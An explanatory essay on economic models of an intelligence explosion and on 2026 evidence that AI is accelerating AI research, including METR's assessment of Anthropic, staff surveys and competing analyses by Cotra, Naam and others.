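Economists already have a model in which research gets harder as it goes on, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how people have adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much research work it can do with a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

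where c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.62, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, when the number of researchers stays the same.

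Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the amount of compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this becomes dA/dt = kA^r, where the returns exponent r is 1 + λ − β. With the values above, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.62, but ideas also become harder to find, which slows it by a factor of 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15 percent, and the next doubling comes sooner. The growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

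The table shows ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, when the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns exponent r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite after about 7.7 years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Bostrom's equation produces the same kinds of growth if design effort rises in proportion to intelligence. Constant recalcitrance then corresponds to r = 1, and his explosive case, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, corresponds to r = 2.

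The bottom row, where r is 0.8, matters for the amplification premise because A rises a thousandfold in about 20 years without an explosion. It then keeps rising, unlike Chalmers's series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent increases, which levels off. Someone could therefore reject the intelligence explosion and still accept that machines can lead to superintelligence, provided nothing else stops the growth.

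The model can establish only so much, because A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. A thousandfold increase means that the same computers can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, or run them faster, without any of them having to be smarter. Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more precise name. In Bostrom's terms, this is a route to speed or collective superintelligence. The AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence. Ord expects the best strategy to combine efficiency and intelligence gains, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound, but nobody has a comparable model of intelligence itself.

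### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate λ/β from past progress. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate, growth in research labour must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, λ/β is about 1.6.

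Publications usually call this ratio the "returns to R&D" and, confusingly, often write it as r too. It differs from the exponent in the growth equation. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. But the ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is, so either can be used to tell whether growth would speed up.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains the ratio with an example. If doubling the number of researchers eventually doubles efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. The article gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models, then discusses the problems of using these estimates in practice, including a shortage of data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which also looks at chess programs, notes that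 frequent measurements of software progress are rare.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used estimates of this kind in 2025 to argue that automated research could well make software progress accelerate. In a related model from the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for the ratio and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. If we spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58 percent chance that the ratio is above 1. After AI took over the research, progress would slow markedly if the ratio were 0.4 and accelerate explosively if it were 3.6.

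Studies of ordinary research don't narrow this down much. Economists who pooled many estimates found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, but only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. That suggests λ and β are both small, and since both are also uncertain, their difference could easily be positive or negative.

AI could improve chip technology and increase chip production, as well as improve software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of these three feedback loops would be enough by itself to sustain accelerating progress: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. Producing more chips doesn't depend on finding new ideas, since twice as many factories can make twice as many chips, but building factories takes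 much longer than editing code. The percentages are the researchers' judgements, supported only by qualitative reasons.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how such loops reinforce each other. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. So returns that are too low for an explosion in software alone might still be high enough for one in the wider economy. The six-year figure depends on the assumption that past trends in AI are a good guide to what AI systems doing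 the research would achieve.

### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad thinks growth in machine intelligence is likely to slow, because research in most fields has become less productive. Pharmaceutical companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

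Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept up this pace only by greatly increasing their research effort, and the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Bostrom had used Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as machines improve. His argument assumed that chipmakers' effort was roughly constant, and Thorstad is right that it wasn't.

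But the same figures are much less discouraging in the growth model. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors about three million times, and an eighteen-fold increase in research effort was enough to achieve that. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to the chips, as an AI workforce might, it would also have grown three million times. On these figures λ/β is about 5, well above the level at which growth speeds up. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, as long as the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty.

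Human research slows down partly because it is hard to keep up with everything already known. Thorstad allows that AI systems doing research would find this easier. But he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so later discoveries are harder whoever makes them.

He also expects physical limits to slow the growth. The transistors in the best chips of 2022 were only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are strong reasons not to assume that Moore's law will continue indefinitely, and they weaken any estimate of future returns that relies on the past growth of chips. They apply less to software, which can improve without smaller transistors.

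Thorstad also objects that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. Chess and Go programs have used exponentially more compute over the years, but their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen only linearly. He adds that transistor counts grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and that it would be absurd to call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

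Ord, who isn't answering Thorstad directly, points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points a player gains multiplies their odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one. That weakens Thorstad's evidence but also supports his demand that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence explain what they are measuring.

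His bottleneck objection doesn't depend on how anyone measures intelligence. Suppose developing a new model takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 days of that work but not the other 10. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the whole job takes 19 days. Even if AI does its part instantly, the job still takes 10 days. Speeding up 90 percent of a process can therefore make the whole at most ten times as fast, and speeding up 99 percent can make it at most a hundred times as fast.

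The arithmetic is simple, so the dispute is about which parts of AI development would stay slow. Thorstad mentions search algorithms, which may already be close to the best possible, along with mining, energy supply and building factories. A tenfold limit would rule out the most extreme scenarios but still allow ten years of progress in one year. Engineers who had reached the limit would also have a strong reason to try to shorten the remaining 10 days.

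### Whether compute would hold research back

The most widely discussed bottleneck is compute. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers with nothing to run experiments on might achieve little more than a thousand would.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Flour and ovens are poor substitutes, since a bakery with one oven can't bake much more bread by buying extra flour. Economists often combine two inputs, here research compute K and labour L, into a total research effort F:

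F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number γ is the weight on compute. Suppose γ is one half, compute stays fixed and labour rises a thousandfold. When σ is 2, research effort rises 266 times. When σ is 1, the formula becomes a product of powers and effort rises about 32 times. When σ is 0.5, effort less than doubles, however much labour is added.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this implies for software progress when the supply of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be greater than β, as in the simple model. If σ is 1, labour is weighted by its share, so (1 − γ)λ must be greater than β. That condition fails when λ is 0.7, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.5. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible,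 because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so companies should use more compute per employee. This response should be stronger the easier it is to replace labour with compute. The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

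The result depended entirely on how the compute input was defined. With the raw amount of research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute and a software explosion would be possible. But testing an idea on a large model takes more compute than testing it on a small one. To account for this, a second version used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest models. It estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company can also run more experiments.

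Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in every year, and they admit it could make the −0.10 estimate badly wrong. The 2.58 estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. They say all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1.

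The important unknown is therefore how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a method that helps a small model usually helps a large one, AI researchers could make up for scarce compute by designing tests that need less of it. If many methods work only in large models, progress would wait for more chips. The wait might sometimes be short, since Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over more research tasks quickly enough.

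There could also be a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that the usual models put no limit on how fast progress can go, given enough researchers. He argues, for example, that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it.

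He proposes a further input, "parallelization technology", meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it is slower still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising, and there might be no explosion even if r is above 1.

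AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Nobody has measured how quickly techniques for doing research in parallel improve. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

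### How long each round takes

The growth equation assumes that software improves continuously and uses each gain immediately. In practice, developers design a model, train it and then use it to help build the next one. Ord's main result is that these separate rounds make a singularity much harder to reach.

Chalmers builds on an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research behind this. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so there are infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, and notes that if each generation were also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would become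 infinite in the same four years. He doesn't expect that to happen, because physical limits apply to both speed and intelligence.

Now suppose that each doubling takes at least six months, because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. The first three doublings still take two years, one year and six months, but every later one also takes six months.

| Time since the start | Every doubling takes 2 years | Doublings shorten without limit | Doublings shorten to 6 months |
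|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 years | 4 times | infinite | 16 times |
| 7 years | 8 times | | 1,024 times |
| 10 years | 32 times | | 65,536 times |

The six-month floor removes the singularity. Growth settles into a steady exponential after three and a half years, but by the tenth year speed is still about 2,000 times what it would have been without AI's help.

Ord proves a general version of this. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds. Capability becomes infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold:

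- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
- Capability rises past every level if there are enough rounds.

A singularity requires the generation times to have a finite total, not just to approach zero. If they are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however much each generation achieves. If they shrink slightly faster, so that their total is finite, even small and diminishing gains per generation can add up to a singularity.

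Yudkowsky's reactor example shows how much generation time matters even when nothing becomes infinite. In Fermi's reactor of 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long because the reaction depended on the small share of neutrons that uranium gives off late. If k had been 1.0006 without those neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

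AI developers seem very unlikely to bring every generation time close to zero. Rewriting the software that lets a model use tools can take seconds, but finding a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Developers can repeat the fast improvements many times, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model and the chips stay the same.

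He therefore thinks a singularity is less likely than a period of faster-than-exponential growth that later settles down. In this scenario, human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the technology approaches some limit.

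The growth rate of AI capability can keep rising without capability ever becoming infinite in a finite time, which is what a singularity means here. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, there is no singularity, though an observer could easily mistake this growth for the start of one. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, however, a growth rate that keeps rising always leads to a singularity.

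None of this makes rapid progress safe or manageable, as Ord stresses. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never rose again, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

### Ceilings and measures

Growth could also stop at a ceiling, and Ord describes several possible ones. The highest is the limit of intelligence, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Resources could impose a lower limit, because our solar system has only the energy of one star and reaching others would take a long time. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits far below what physics allows. Training data may leave out things that people know but never write down. The first system in the series might also have flaws that its successors can't overcome.

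The amplification premise requires the ceiling to be above the level of superintelligence. The physical comparison with the brain suggests that the highest limits are above that level, but it is much weaker evidence about whether neural networks trained on the available data could get that far. A series of machines might improve at first, then stop at a level above the best human but far below Chalmers's superintelligence. People or machines would then have to find a different approach to continue the series. Ord warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end at the same place, or that the result would be perfectly rational.

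It may also be hard to tell how far a series has got, because some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite if the system is perfectly reliable, even though its success rate has only risen to 100 percent. Ord says the same of the "time horizon", a popular measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It tracks the length of task that AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer work in METR's test, but it might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

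Efficiency has a similar weakness. If rewarding models for correct answers doesn't work well where a computer can't check the answer, even unlimited efficiency might not produce a machine that surpasses people at everything.

Ord shows that measurements of the returns over any limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve. Returns can be high for years and then fall, as Thorstad expects, or be low for years and then rise. A measured value above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is some evidence against it, but the available measurements are rough, and small differences near 1 completely change the long-run result. Ord recommends also watching how the returns change over time and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their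 generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

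## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

The models of an intelligence explosion describe what would happen if AI did all AI research. AI already does some of that research at the leading companies, so people can measure part of the effect directly.

Three things are easy to confuse: the share of research that AI does, how much faster research goes as a result, and whether that speed-up is growing. The share can rise without research getting faster. If software drew all of an architect's plans overnight, the building would still have to wait for planning permission. Research can also speed up without exploding, if AI doubles the pace of progress and the pace then stays there. An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

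### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

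A reader replying to an analysis of that figure by Thomas Kwa of METR worked out a limit on how much faster coding alone can raise output. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work as before. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their output. So an eightfold rise suggests that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers are now producing code they once would have thought not worth writing.

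Some of it is clearly the second kind. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the job. But Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so although they were useful, they didn't save anyone four years of work.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, cites a figure from the company Anthropic that covers more than writing code. In August, AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

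People who supervise AI only at a high level still choose the direction of the research. In a September 2026 essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out that Anthropic's graph of Claude's role shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of research tasks, but completing none of them autonomously.

Naam also uses internal figures from OpenAI, which sorted research tasks by how long a person would need for them. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86 percent of the time. A research project contains many tasks. If failures were independent, a model with that success rate would complete ten such tasks in a row 22 percent of the time and thirty in a row 1 percent of the time. The real odds are better because models can catch some of their own mistakes.

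Models perform much better on public benchmarks. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed at 80 percent of coding tasks that take people three hours. At OpenAI, the models reached 80 percent only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, but he reasonably takes the gap as a warning against judging progress in real research from benchmarks alone.

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and there is a quick way to score the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

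Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0 percent was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100 percent was the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

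The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. The sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the test mainly to compare models with one another, which seems right.

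People outside the companies have little direct evidence. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so without further help, and found some improvements when he asked for them. The new model was far weaker than the system that made it, as he expected given the little computing power available. The experiment shows that AI can carry out many of the steps of making a language model, but not that it can think of whatever is needed to make one better than itself.

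### How much faster research goes

The most thorough attempt to measure the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models.

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam quotes a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the original index corresponds to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can complete. By that rule, if a company's models gain points twice as fast, the length of the tasks they can complete doubles twice as often.

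Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

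METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI supplied only half of the increase, the figure would be about 1.3.

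The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

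The redactions are a bigger problem. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers now have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration came from AI, which is the most important question here.

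METR has at least been willing to criticise Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

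Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model put the figure at about 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) gave general reasons to distrust such surveys, including small samples, question framing and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

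Large individual gains and a modest overall gain can both be real, though. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year, 6 from better algorithms and 4 from training with more compute. To gain 20 points a year while compute still contributes 4, algorithms must contribute 16, which means improving 2.7 times as fast.

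Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' labour has to speed up by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about 7. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

| Share of earlier progress that came from algorithms | How much faster algorithms must improve to double overall progress | Labour speed-up needed |
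|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 60% | 2.7 times | 7.1 times |
| 80% | 2.25 times | 5.1 times |

Cotra then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the company needs ever more labour to keep up the new pace. She finds it striking that this is close to the staff's figure of 12. But the agreement depends on her assumption about how well labour can substitute for compute. If labour is a poor enough substitute, no amount of it alone would double progress, so something else must have contributed.

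Her reasoning also works in the other direction. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI was making engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

All of this assumes that better algorithms drive much of the progress, and recent disclosures support that. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text (lower is better) before developers train it further with rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* summarises his comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. So OpenAI got large gains from the training that follows pretraining, with hardly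 any improvement in pretraining itself.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish says that a large part of the recent gains came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs grow little. He still considers compute an important foundation, and researchers and AI agents need plenty of it to look for better algorithms.

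### Whether the speed-up is growing

Estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn of 2026. Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The rise is what we would expect if the speed-up were growing, but it could also be noise, since METR's confidence interval starts at 1.5.

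Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound very quickly, since better models would speed up researchers even more. She writes that naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. METR itself is more cautious. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more information came in, and says it isn't confident in the conclusion.

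Naam disagrees. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's comparison to a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, and the reaction sustains itself if k is at least 1. Naam's estimate would put k between 0.1 and 0.2. Every 100 units of progress would lead to 10 to 20 more, those would lead to 1 to 4 more, and the process would die out after adding a total of 11 to 25 units.

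Naam expects diminishing returns to persist even after AI can improve itself without human help. He thinks a runaway loop would probably require a major conceptual breakthrough, though he expects AI to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. If returns diminish less steeply than he assumes, the loop could be much closer to sustaining itself. Davidson and Houlden's range for the returns to research was 0.4 to 3.6, and the loop sustains itself above 1. Even if the true value were 0.4, returns would have to be only 2.5 times higher to reach 1, rather than 5 to 10 times higher.

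METR's report came out after Naam's essay and doesn't refute it. A model could double the pace of research now and still do little to speed up later progress, if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. But the report weakens the impression left by OpenAI's figures that models that need so much help can't be contributing much. METR heard at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and was making few fully autonomous contributions. Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but thinks AI will soon be strongly superhuman in most respects either way.

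Chan and colleagues argue the opposite of Naam. The group includes the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, while developers can run as many copies of an AI researcher as their computers allow. Automating the work could therefore add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and this workforce would grow as the AI improved. They think preliminary evidence suggests that using AI to improve AI could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, and compress years of progress into months or less.

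How much a workforce of millions would achieve depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from their data. Chan and colleagues write that an explosion "could" happen, which is as much as the evidence supports. Anthropic's jump from 1 to 26 percent shows how fast AI is taking over the work, but the share can't keep growing at that rate because it can't exceed 100 percent.

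Another model, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), rules out an explosion driven by software alone by assuming that algorithms improve because companies invest in compute. The paper fits the model to data from 2019–2025, when compute and the length of tasks that AI could complete both grew at constant rates. METR's finding that progress doubled without faster growth in training compute counts against that assumption, but not conclusively, because Anthropic might have put much more compute into experiments or into running its AI researchers.

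Better measurements of the returns to research could narrow the disagreement, but the standard method has a known bias. It can overestimate the returns because some new algorithms help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to explain how this happens.

Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations to train its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain appeared only because the company used more compute, which it couldn't do in an explosion driven by software alone. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms might be only 2.5 times as efficient, which is about a quarter less progress on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 1.2 for the returns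 would then fall to 0.91 and no longer predict an explosion.

Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He asks them to publish the data, which would improve the estimates. Collecting it would take little compute, since the companies could train their new algorithms at last year's scale.

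### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, how that would unfold, whether companies would release the systems, and how to respond to the risks.

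Most of them (seventeen) expected AI to become very good at programming first, then take over parts of research and finally run whole projects. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would happen after AI could do research on its own, and when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

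The company researchers may have seen more. Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies would increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves, and METR's estimate relies partly on models the public can't use. But people who choose to work at these companies may also have been more inclined to believe in rapid progress before they joined.

The sample can't show how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 percent agreed to take part. They found some of the people they invited by searching for publications on self-improvement and others through recommendations, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented.

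### How to tell a loop from a one-off gain

After one year, a sustained loop and a one-off gain can look the same. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index. The table shows the points gained each year if AI doubles the pace once, compared with if the pace doubles every year.

| Year | One-off gain | Growing speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 10 | 10 |
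| First | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 20 | 40 |
| Third | 20 | 80 |

METR's data cover only about the first year. By late 2027, the two columns should differ enough to tell apart, even with measurements as rough as today's.

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without setting off an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, around when companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to rely more on training by reward. AI was writing very little of Anthropic's code at the time, so the acceleration probably came from people finding a better way to train models rather than from AI improving itself.

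The acceleration at Anthropic could partly be another such step. Mowshowitz notes that, judging by the released models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once when Mythos arrived and that the pace hasn't changed since. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. As Anthropic releases them or their successors, outsiders will be able to check whether scores keep climbing at the faster rate.

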